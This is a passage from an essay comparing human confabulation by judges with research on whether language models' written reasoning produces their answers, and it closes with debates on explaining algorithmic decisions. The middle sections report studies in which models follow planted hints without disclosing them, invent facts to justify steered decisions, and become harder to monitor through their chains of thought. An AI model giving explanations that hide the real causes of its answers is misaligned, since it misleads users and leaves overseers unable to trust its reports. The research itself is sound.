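A third experiment is closer to the parole case. People watched an interview with a teacher with a European accent, who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Those who saw the cold version denied that disliking him had affected these ratings, and thought that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him. A judge who made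 the same mistake might sincerely report that a prisoner's weak plans for life after release had made her dislike him, when her dislike had made the plans seem weak.

People also credit influences that have no effect. Students read a scene from a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib did not change how moving they found the scene, but 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. A similar share of students who had not read it predicted that it would. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour much as an outsider would, by picking a plausible cause. Such explanations are right when the real cause happens to be plausible and easy to notice, as a recent assault would be in a parole file.

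### Objections to the stockings study

Nisbett and Wilson raised several objections themselves. They had mostly chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, though their own guesses about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. And someone who names a different cause may be naming the more important one.

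These influences are also hard to detect because they show up only when groups are compared. If the word pairs raised the share of students who said "Tide" from 10 to 20 percent, about half of those who said it would have done so anyway. For them, "my mother uses Tide" may have been the full explanation. A shopper who sees one row of stockings once cannot discover the effect of position by thinking harder, and a judge cannot tell from one hearing whether she is harsher before lunch.

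*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics of introspection have tested the wrong thing. It says that people introspect on the process of deciding, whereas the stockings study was about what had caused that process. This may be a sound defence of introspection, but it does not help a losing party who wants to know what caused the ruling.

### Swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested whether individuals would give reasons for a choice they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand the person the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

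People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 percent. Counting what they said afterwards, they noticed at most 26 percent. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Independent raters found their explanations of swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as their explanations of choices that had not been swapped. Johansson and colleagues called this *choice blindness*. According to the British Psychological Society, Johansson thought follow-up interviews had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the swaps but were afraid to say so. In a later experiment with tastes and smells, described by Hall (2010), people noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

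Some of the explanations must have been confabulation, because people praised features that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said he had liked her smile. Many were too vague to classify.

The experiment shows that people can fluently and confidently give reasons for a choice they did not make, so fluency and confidence are poor evidence that a reason is real. Their explanations of the choices they did make may still have been true. Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that confabulation is the norm, because the two kinds of explanation looked so similar. But they would also look similar if people report their real reasons when they remember them and fill in the gaps when they don't. The choices in the experiment also had no consequences. A judge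 would surely notice if someone changed "refused" to "granted" in her ruling, though she might not notice if a clerk's draft refused parole on a slightly different ground from the one she had in mind.

### The chicken and the shovel

The most dramatic confabulations come from patients whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. The left hemisphere handles the right side of the visual field and controls the right hand, and the right hemisphere does the same for the left (Gazzaniga, 1998). Usually only the left hemisphere can produce speech.

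In the best-known test, researchers showed a picture of a chicken claw to one patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to the right, then asked the patient to point to related pictures. The right hand chose a chicken and the left hand a shovel. According to Gazzaniga's account on a Planetary Society page, when asked why, the patient said that the claw went with the chicken and that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed". The snow scene had prompted the choice of the shovel, but the hemisphere that was speaking had never received that information.

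These patients have a history of epilepsy and major brain surgery, whereas a healthy judge's two hemispheres share what they see. Even in the patients, the separation is incomplete. Scientific American's *Spheres of Influence* notes that an emotional picture shown to one hemisphere still affects the judgement of the other. That may be a better comparison with the parole judge than the shovel example, since she too could feel irritated without knowing why.

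### When people know what moved them

Recent research gives a more favourable picture of self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 Americans. In some, participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine respects, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given each one. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices.

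In two studies of people choosing between homes, the average correlation between the weight people said they gave each feature and the weight they actually gave it was 0.80 and 0.86. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44. About half of the people had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when those people were excluded. When people chose between films, the average correlation was 0.57.

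Morris and colleagues also tested Nisbett and Wilson's idea that people explain their own choices only as an outsider would. They showed other participants all of someone's choices and paid them to estimate the weights accurately. These observers estimated them less accurately than the people who had made the choices, even though those people had no such incentive. So people seem to know something about their own decisions that they do not get from watching themselves or from general beliefs about how people choose.

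Other results are less encouraging. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a 2024 study of how parents choose schools, reports that the correlation in earlier research was typically between 0.40 and 0.70. In a student thesis, Farber (2026) found that 471 people had limited awareness of what drove their food choices.

Morris and colleagues made self-knowledge easier by listing every relevant feature on the screen and telling people at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had no reason to think about position, so the two sets of results are compatible. People may know quite well how they weighed the things they deliberately compared but know little about influences that never occurred to them. If so, the parole judge can probably say whether the assault mattered more to her than the lack of a home, but her account of whether the prisoner's surliness mattered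 is unreliable.

### Evidence that shifts toward the verdict

Experiments by the legal scholar Dan Simon and the psychologist Keith Holyoak suggest that decisions and the reasons for them often develop together. The realists, by contrast, described judges who decide first and look for reasons afterward.

In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) had students judge a libel case. An investor called Smith had posted a negative message online about a software company, Quest, which soon went bankrupt and sued him. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether the message was well founded, whether Smith had acted out of spite, and whether the internet was more like a newspaper, which libel law covered, or a telephone system, which it did not.

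Before the students saw the case, they rated similar arguments in unrelated settings. On a scale from −5 (for Smith) to 5 (for Quest), those who would later rule for Quest averaged 0.37 and those who would rule for Smith averaged −0.20. After the verdict, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56, and the ratings on all six points had moved toward the student's own verdict. The students split almost evenly, 26 for Quest and 22 for Smith, but three-quarters of them gave one of the two highest ratings for confidence.

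The students might have been rationalizing a verdict they had already reached. To check, Holyoak and Simon told some students to wait for another judge's ruling in a related case before deciding, and had them rate the arguments while they waited. Most of the shift in ratings had already happened. But these students had just stated which way they were leaning, which may have committed them to that side. Simon, Pham and colleagues therefore had half of a new group rate the arguments before stating any leaning, in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making* (2001). They again found a shift among students who had put off deciding, and in further experiments they found one among students who only had to memorize or understand the case.

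They favour an explanation called *constraint satisfaction*. Each belief strengthens the beliefs it fits and weakens those it conflicts with. Thinking that the message was unfounded is a reason to rule for Quest, and leaning toward Quest makes the message look more unfounded. The beliefs keep influencing each other until they form one consistent set. Some of this is reasonable, since a man who posts an unfounded message is more likely to be spiteful. But whether society should regulate speech on the internet has no bearing on whether Smith broke a company rule, and the correlation between the students' ratings on those two points still rose from 0.18 to 0.43.

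Other researchers have found similar shifts outside the law. *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* reports such a shift in people choosing between job offers. Lee and Holyoak (2024) call the tendency of ratings to move apart around a choice "highly robust". Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, regard the process as generally useful but warn that a single mistaken or overweighted element can distort the rest.

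The parole judge's dislike could be such an element. It might make the assault look more recent and the eight months without incident less impressive, so that by the time she decided, the file would seem to require refusal. In three studies in *Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like*, mock jurors who felt more contempt or anger toward a defendant also took a harsher view of evidence that had nothing to do with his behaviour. The researchers measured these feelings instead of assigning them at random, so the harsher view of the evidence may partly have caused the feelings. But if feelings do affect how judges see evidence, that would explain how they could respond to a defendant's character and sincerely write only about law and policy.

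An opinion produced in this way does not fit neatly into the realists' account. Its reasons helped to produce the ruling, so it is not a post hoc rationalization, but those reasons came to seem stronger as the ruling took shape. In *A Third View of the Black Box*, Simon (2004) argues that the same thing happens in trials. In *Legal Reasoning*, Ellsworth (2005) observes that American judges typically present their decisions as inevitable. Realists tended to treat this certainty as a pose. The results from Holyoak and Simon's students suggest that a judge may really feel it, even in a case that could easily have gone the other way.

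A judge may also forget that she ever had doubts. In a smaller experiment, students tried to recall, a week after their verdict, how they had first rated the arguments. Those who had ruled for Smith remembered an average rating of −1.32, but their actual average was −0.30. Those who had ruled for Quest remembered theirs almost exactly, so the evidence is weak. It does fit Hutcheson's remark that once he had made a decision, he lost sight of how he had reached it.

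### Reasoning as something people do for others

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved mainly to help people justify themselves to others, persuade them, and judge their arguments. This would explain why someone thinking alone mostly finds support for what she already believes and stops at the first decent argument, leaving others to point out any flaws.

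Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested part of this idea in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016) with a trick like the swapped photographs. They asked people to solve reasoning problems and give arguments for their answers, then showed them one of their own arguments as if someone else had written it. More than half of those who did not notice the trick rejected their own argument.

Claims about why reasoning evolved are hard to test, but this result supports Schwartzman's argument that judges should publish their reasons so that others can find mistakes in them. Publication is then useful even if the reasons are partly confabulated, as long as someone who disagrees with the decision reads them.

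### From students to judges

Most of these experiments involved students or shoppers who spent a few minutes on a question that did not matter to them. Judges know the law, decide similar cases for years, hear from both sides and may deliberate for weeks.

Legal training alone does not seem to prevent bias in weighing evidence. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, gave summaries of real cases to judges, prosecutors, attorneys and laypeople. The order of the evidence affected judgements in every group. People also reacted more strongly to a piece of evidence if they had first evaluated, rather than just read, evidence pointing the other way. The researchers found no evidence that the professionals were less prone to either bias. Warnings may not help much either. *Diverging Decisions*, a 2025 study of jury procedures,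 cites research in which mock jurors interpreted new evidence to fit the verdict they favoured, even after being instructed not to.

More time could improve a judge's decision or make it worse. Six of the 30 students whom Holyoak and Simon asked for a preliminary leaning later ruled the other way without learning anything new, so an early leaning is not yet a decision. A judge with several weeks may also receive another brief or an objection from a colleague. But the students who kept to their first leaning became more confident in it, also without new information, so a judge who spends weeks alone with her first impression may only get used to it.

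The laboratory findings probably apply best to judges who decide quickly and alone, or nearly alone, like those on the Israeli parole boards. They apply less well to an appeal court where three judges exchange drafts for months. Even there, colleagues can test only the arguments a judge shows them, and they may share her blind spots.

### A double standard for machines

If people often misdescribe why they acted, it may seem unfair to demand better of a computer program. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues make this argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They think critics overestimate how transparent human decisions are, and so hold algorithms to an unrealistic standard. People justify what they do by citing beliefs, aims and reasons, without describing what happened in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues argue that explanations of algorithms should take a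 similar form instead of describing how the program works internally.

A list of a million weights would be useless to a woman whose loan application the program rejected. She wants to know whether her postcode made the difference, and people ask the same kind of question about judges. One can agree that an explanation should be in terms of reasons and still insist that the reasons be true.

The evidence of confabulation also supports having courts check people's stated motives more carefully, as they already do when they compare how an employer treated Black and white workers. It supports giving machines the same leniency as people only if that leniency is justified, and not just unavoidable because nobody can rerun a person's decisions. The study of home rentals also suggests that people know more about their reasons than the double-standard argument assumes.

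In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard. They identify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people, and apply their argument to automated transport. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, engineers need more than the kind of explanation a human driver might give, such as that the car mistook her for a shadow. They need to know which part of the system failed, because thousands of other cars may have the same fault, whereas one driver's lapse of attention does not spread to other drivers.

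Another reply is that people can answer questions about their reasons. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* (Slosser and Olsen, 2025) quotes the legal scholars Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who deny that humans are black boxes in the relevant sense, because we commonly ask people what moved them, accept their answers and use them to examine the decision. Slosser and Olsen respond that motives are hidden inside the human mind and that, legally, all that should matter is how well an institution's reasons justify its decision. They add that people's habit of inventing explanations for their own behaviour is one of the main reasons the law requires decisions to be explainable and reviewable.

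Questioning is good at exposing lies and contradictions, but much less useful against sincere mistakes. When Nisbett and Wilson's interviewers asked the shoppers directly whether position had affected their choice, the shoppers denied it and seemed sincere. Litigants may not question judges in this way, so Sarid and Ben-Zvi's reply works better for a manager than for a court.

People can be held to the reasons they give even if they do not know their real ones. A judge's published reason commits her in later cases whether or not it was her real one, and if she ignores it, her colleagues can criticise her and her reputation may suffer. A program has no reputation to lose, and blaming it achieves nothing. The bank's managers can take the blame and answer questions about the program, but they cannot truthfully say whether the postcode affected its decision unless someone has tested it.

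## Tests of whether language models' stated reasons produce their answers

Researchers can run tests on a language model that no judge would undergo. They can rerun a case with one detail changed, delete the model's reasoning before it answers, or measure its internal activity before it writes anything. These tests directly address whether the stated reasons produced the result, which the legal realists could only infer about judges.

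Many current models are *reasoning models*, which write a long chain of thought, which developers often call "thinking", and then a shorter answer for the user. The thinking is a little like a judge's private notes, and the answer is like her opinion. Either text can be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't give the reasons that produced the answer.

### Planting a cue

A common test uses a hint:

1. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
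2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor prefers it.
3. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably changed its answer.
4. They check whether the model's text mentions the hint.

The general's remorse was a cue of this kind in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that models could follow such cues while writing convincing explanations that left them out. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested reasoning models in 2025 and found that the rate at which the chain of thought revealed the hint was often below 20 percent. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) describe both studies in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*.

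In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) found that reasoning models acknowledge hints more often in their thinking than in their answers. The study covered 10,506 cases in which 12 models chose the wrong option that a hint had suggested. In 55.4 percent of them, the thinking contained words related to the hint but the answer did not. In another 11.8 percent, neither did, so the answer acknowledged the hint in about a third of cases. The share of cases with the hint only in the thinking varied widely between models. It was 19.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash.

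An omission is not always misleading, because a short answer must leave out most of the thinking. Keyword matching cannot show whether the model relied on a hint or mentioned it only to reject it. *Lie to Me* (2026) therefore has three other language models read the thinking and decide whether the answer depended on the hint. A case does not count as faithful if the thinking mentions the hint only to question or dismiss it. But these models see at most 4,000 characters, so they can miss an admission elsewhere in a long text.

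*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) put the cue in the model's thinking itself. One inserted sentence, for example, recommended leaving Einstein out of the answer because "his name has been co-opted by pseudo-scientific groups". Such sentences changed what the models wrote, but the models did not disclose this. Here the thinking helped produce the answer, contrary to what a realist would expect, but the explanation given to the user was unfaithful.

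### Asking a question backwards

Tests with planted hints are artificial, so they cannot show how often models rationalize in ordinary use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used no hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no, and asked each question ten times.

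One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When the question was reversed, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200. In one of these incorrect answers, it didn't compare the hemispheres and instead argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. A judge who reads a precedent narrowly when one side relies on it and broadly when the other does can be criticized for the same inconsistency, though each opinion may look reasonable on its own.

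Other models changed the facts instead of the argument, for instance giving the same film two different release dates. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general leaning toward yes or no on questions of that type. By this standard, 13.5 percent of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 percent for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and 0.04 percent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. A larger thinking allowance did not always help. With a small one, Claude sometimes declined to answer for lack of information, but with a much larger one it invented reasons for a yes or a no.

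These low rates are encouraging for reasoning models, at least on simple factual comparisons. The cause of the remaining contradictions is less certain. The model may have leaned toward "no" first and produced an argument afterward, or the changed wording may have led it to recall different facts, which then produced the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because they detected some of the leaning inside the model before it began to reason.

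### Removing or replacing the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested more directly whether a model's stated reasoning produces its answer. They cut off the reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. If the answer stops changing by the third sentence, for example, the later sentences probably did not produce it. The researchers warned that the reasoning could still be faithful in such cases.

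*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly gave the same answer with and without written steps when they leaned strongly toward one answer from the start. Their reasoning was more often unfaithful when they leaned only weakly. An unchanged answer is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning was unfaithful.

In tests on five small models that were not reasoning models, Cox and colleagues replaced the models' written reasoning in two ways. Replacing it with three dots changed at most 20 percent of correct answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with reasoning that contained a mistake changed many more. On questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, the faulty reasoning changed over half of every model's answers, even though written reasoning hardly helped most of the models with this task. A model can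 therefore reach an answer without its written reasoning and still change that answer when given a bad argument, as a clerk's draft might sway a judge with a firm hunch.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) turned such tests into scores in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*. Let p be the probability that the model gives its answer after its original reasoning, and q the probability that it gives the same answer when told not to reason:

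necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the score is 0.91, close to the maximum of 1. If p and q are equal, it is 0. But the score can mislead when a model is nearly certain. If p is 0.99 and q is 0.90, the score is still 0.83, even though the model would have given the same answer nine times in ten without reasoning.

Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, that text may not state its real reasons. Liu and colleagues trained one version of a model to write its reasoning in a coded form, and another to write about an unrelated problem while working out the answer internally. Two further tests can detect these faults. In one, a second model rewords the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the answer then becomes less probable, the original model was relying on something other than the meaning. In the other, the researchers replace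 the reasoning with reasoning about a different problem, such as a date calculation when the question is about a string of digits. If the answer stays as probable as before, the content did not matter. The test scores broadly identified each fault, but these faults were deliberately trained, and natural ones may be harder to detect.

Developers sometimes produce post hoc reasoning deliberately. When they have questions with good answers but no worked reasoning to train on, they may show a model both the question and the answer and ask it to write the steps in between. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much seeing the answer reduced a model's uncertainty about each next word. Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end made its reasoning share fewer words with the answer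 but depend on it more. Reasoning that appears to work toward an answer may therefore depend heavily on an answer the model has already seen.

### Reading a decision before the reasoning begins

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, as it processes text. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked in these numbers for a decision the model had not yet written down. They used requests where a model had to choose whether to call a tool, such as a program that looks up the weather. They recorded the activations just before the model began thinking and trained a *probe*, a simple formula that weights the numbers to predict whether the model will call the tool.

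The probe's score was how often it ranked a random case where the model used a tool above a random case where the model did not. Guessing would score 0.5. Across two small reasoning models and two sets of requests, the probe scored above 0.9 in all four combinations and above 0.95 in three. More than 80 percent of the time, its early prediction also matched the decision it read at the end of the model's thinking.

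That supports the claim that the decision often comes before the reasoning, but not that the reasoning has no effect. The probe may only detect that a request plainly matches one of the available tools, which is also a good reason to use that tool. One of the two collections can also include requests with no tools available, for which the outcome is easy to predict.

Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore tried to change the decision by *steering*. They averaged the activations before tool use and before no tool use, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, v. While the model was running, they added a multiple of it:

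new activations = old activations + α × v

A positive α pushes the model toward using a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. According to the paper's summary, these pushes reversed 7 to 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and the benchmark. In the detailed results, the strongest settings reversed 11 to 79 percent. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task did not reverse any decisions.

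The thinking often adapted to the new decision. In one request, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool available set the volume. The unsteered model responded that it could not play music. The steered model's thinking noted the same problem but suggested that the user might want the volume set, and the model set it to 100. Two other language models classified how the text had changed, and their classifications agreed in 58 cases where steering had made one of the models, Qwen3-4B, use a tool on the main benchmark. In 53 of these, the thinking included invented facts or intentions that supported the call, and in the other five it dismissed an obstacle. When steering stopped the same model from using a tool, the thinking more often showed long hesitation than invention.

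These models produced reasons for a decision that someone else had imposed, much as people did for photographs they had not chosen. This doesn't show that the models rationalize when nobody interferes. The researchers also kept adding the signal while the model wrote, so the signal may have altered the reasoning directly. At full strength, steering worked better on Qwen3-4B with thinking on than off (for example, 62 percent against 29 percent when pushing it toward tools on the main benchmark). That would be hard to explain if the thinking had no effect on the decision, though a longer text also gives the signal more chances to act.

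Cox and colleagues found similar behaviour in models that had to answer yes or no. When steered toward "yes" on a question about sport, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew the conclusion that followed. In other cases the model stated true premises and then gave an answer that they did not support, so the written argument clearly did not produce the answer. But Cox and colleagues had little success steering one reasoning model, so there is still no general result about how easily an early decision controls such models.

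### When the model needs the written steps

Whether reasoning produces an answer depends a great deal on the task. Cox and colleagues' results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest model they tested, show the pattern:

| Task | Correct without reasoning (%) | Correct with reasoning (%) | Score of the early probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4 | 87.8 | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8 | 88.6 | 0.996 |
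| Judging statements about sport | 77.8 | 89.0 | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4 | 89.6 | 0.878 |

The probe could predict the answer almost perfectly in advance where reasoning made no difference to accuracy, but it did worst where reasoning helped most, presumably because the model was still working out the answer as it wrote.

Liu and colleagues used harder tasks, such as counting the business days between two dates. A small model solved three of these tasks 15 to 18 percent of the time without written steps and 92 to 100 percent of the time with them. The realists' charge cannot be true of most of those answers, because the model did not have them before it wrote the steps. But the researchers picked tasks with this gap, so the figures do not show how common such tasks are.

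A structural reason for the gap is that a model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can complete internally before producing the next piece of text. Writing lets it store an intermediate result and return to it. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), cites an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which written steps brought large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic. Elsewhere, they helped much less or even made performance worse.

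The evidence is mixed on whether larger models rely more on their written reasoning. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) found that larger models follow their written steps more, regardless of how developers trained them afterward. Yet *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that even in grade-school mathematics, correct answers often come with invalid steps, especially on harder problems. A model may thus need to write something without needing every step to be right. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better are also better at reasoning they never write down, and concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

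Legal questions probably fall on both sides of this divide. Working out whether a claim was filed too late, when several events have paused and restarted the time limit, resembles the date problems. Deciding whether a prisoner is too dangerous to release looks more like judging social behaviour. If the pattern carries over, a model's written reasons are weakest as evidence of how it reached its answer in discretionary cases, where the law does least to determine the result and the losing party has the most reason to ask what determined it. But none of these studies tested parole decisions, and most of the models were small.

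### Hidden reasoning in human rights cases

Outsiders cannot run most of these tests on the most widely used commercial models. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, a study of recent European Court of Human Rights cases on freedom of expression. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts and the national law as the Court had stated them, and asked for a legal assessment and a prediction of whether the Court had found a violation. Some prompts let the model choose its method. Others supplied an expert's four-step version of the Court's test, or had the model derive the steps from the Court's official guide. The four steps are to determine whether the state interfered with free expression, and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society.

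Three senior law students rated the assessments in 22 cases. Their average rating for how fully the model carried out the steps rose from 3.95 out of 5 without guidance to 4.45 with the expert's instructions. But the model predicted the outcome correctly in 82 percent of cases without guidance and 77 percent with either kind of guidance, a difference of one case. Always guessing "violation" would also have been right in 77 percent of cases. The assessments that led to correct predictions were not noticeably fuller than the others.

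Better instructions improved the opinion but barely changed the result. The model may have settled on an outcome and then written whatever argument the instructions called for, or the facts may have supported the same outcome under any sensible method. Twenty-two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

*Tergek v Türkiye*, a case about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, gives a stronger hint. The model wrote that its analysis "strongly supports a finding that the interference was not lawful". An unlawful interference violates the Convention, so the model should have stopped there and found a violation. Instead, it did not draw that conclusion and went on to the remaining steps. This finding apparently did not determine its prediction. A reader could discover that from the text alone only because the argument was inconsistent.

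GPT-5.4 also produced hidden reasoning before writing its assessment. OpenAI charged for an average of about 1,700 to 3,550 tokens (short pieces of text) of this reasoning per case, compared with roughly 960 to 1,340 for the assessment. OpenAI does not release the hidden text, and the summary it may provide instead was empty in half the cases without guidance. Raina and colleagues left the hidden reasoning out of their ratings and compared it to a student's notes in an exam or to the Court's undisclosed deliberations. They warned that a fluent assessment does not guarantee that its stated reasons produced the decision.

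The comparison between a model's hidden reasoning and judges' deliberations is fair as a description. But courts keep deliberations secret partly so that judges can speak frankly to one another, and a model has no colleagues, so OpenAI would need another defence for its secrecy. A lawyer could still rerun a case with the applicant's nationality changed, but she would need OpenAI's help to replace the hidden reasoning or read the model's activations.

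## What to demand of algorithms, real reasons or good ones

Scholars disagree about whether people turned down by an algorithm should have a right to know what decided their case. Some think a good reason for the result is enough, others want the reason that produced it, and a few deny that an algorithm can give a legal reason at all.

### A loan refused for a missed payment

Suppose a lender's program considers only two things: whether an applicant has missed a payment, and whether her postcode is on a list of areas where many earlier borrowers failed to repay. Each counts as 1 if true and 0 if false:

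score = −1.0 + (0.8 × missed payment) + (1.2 × postcode flag)

A higher score means a higher risk, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above zero. One applicant has missed a payment and lives in a flagged area, so she scores 1.0. The lender refuses her and cites the missed payment in its letter.

| Missed payment | Postcode flag | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1.0 | Refused |
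| No | Yes | 0.2 | Refused |
| Yes | No | −0.2 | Approved |
| No | No | −1.0 | Approved |

Her missed payment may justify the refusal, since a careful lender might refuse someone for that. But without the missed payment she would have scored 0.2 and still been refused. Without the postcode flag she would have scored −0.2 and got the loan. The postcode decided her case, and the table shows that it decides every other case too.

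A more technical letter could also mislead her. It could state that her score is 2.0 points higher than that of an applicant with neither mark against her, and that the missed payment added 0.8 of those points, or 40 percent. That would be correct about her score, but the missed payment contributed nothing to the refusal, because adding or removing it never changes the result.

### Why a good reason might be enough

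The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield would probably accept the lender's letter. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, discuss her argument that a bank may give any legitimate reason that fits the data, even if the bank does not know why its program refused the loan. A low income would be a legitimate reason, but the applicant's race would not.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, supports a similar view by distinguishing discovery from justification. He argues that technical explanations of a credit program belong to discovery, while borrowers need a justification. Lawyers in earlier studies were unsure how to interpret the output of explanation tools, which banks use mainly to improve their own models. Górski wants lenders to state the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument connecting them to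 the result. A Polish judge who follows an expert's opinion cannot justify her ruling just by writing that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit agency should meet the same standard.

Górski is right that most borrowers couldn't use a list of weights, but the lender could tell the applicant in a sentence whether her postcode changed the result. Górski also wants borrowers to have knowledge they can act on. This counts against the lender's letter, because if the applicant waits until the missed payment disappears from her record and reapplies, she will score 0.2 and the lender will refuse her again.

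In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) defend a more demanding version. They argue that people can trust a program without understanding it, as they trust paracetamol even though scientists do not fully understand how the drug relieves pain. Understanding is also not enough for trust. Patients would trust a system for allocating organs less if they learned that it lowered the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Appeal judges review a trial judge's stated reasons without trying to find out her real ones. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable program if they can justify its decisions.

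They look beyond the individual case for that justification. In one of their examples, a program ranks a hundred people who need a kidney, giving the first 50 places to white patients in their fifties in poor health and the other 50 to Black patients in their twenties in good health. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify this ranking to a Black patient in 57th place. By this standard, the lender would have to defend refusing everyone in the flagged areas while approving people elsewhere who had missed payments, which would be much harder than writing the letter.

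The comparison with paracetamol is weaker than it looks. A drug trial can compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not, but a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its program can therefore look reliable while turning away many good borrowers. The comparison with appeals has an exception, which Babic and colleagues mention in a footnote. Evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would be relevant. If so, other influences that the law forbids might be relevant too, and a reviewer who considers only the stated reasons would miss them.

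The best-known proposal of this kind for judges comes from the American law professor Eugene Volokh, who argues in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that we should in principle accept software as a judge if it regularly beats human judges in opinion-writing competitions and is secure against hacking. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) described the test as a legal version of the Turing test, in which a panel of people compares the opinions.

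Such a panel would judge how well the program argues. In cases where a good opinion is possible for either side, a program could win the competition while deciding by nationality. The panel would notice only if it saw pairs of cases that differed in one irrelevant detail, like the appeals of the Serb and the Croat general. Using such pairs would make the competition a much better test, but it would no longer test only the quality of the opinions.

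### Why the reason might have to be the real one

Babic and Cohen compare explanation programs to a court clerk. A prisoner asks the clerk why the judge refused him parole. The clerk does not know, so he looks through that morning's decisions and notices that everyone she released had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. He tells the prisoner that the reason was his lack of a diploma. If everyone she released had worn a blue T-shirt, that pattern would have fitted the decisions just as well. The clerk would have known not to mention it, but a program that only searches for patterns has no way to rule it out.

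Widely used explanation tools, such as LIME and SHAP, fit a simple formula to a complicated program's behaviour near one applicant, so the formula may be wrong about another. Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design". In one of their examples, two students rejected by a law school's program could compare letters and find that the rule given to each would have admitted the other.

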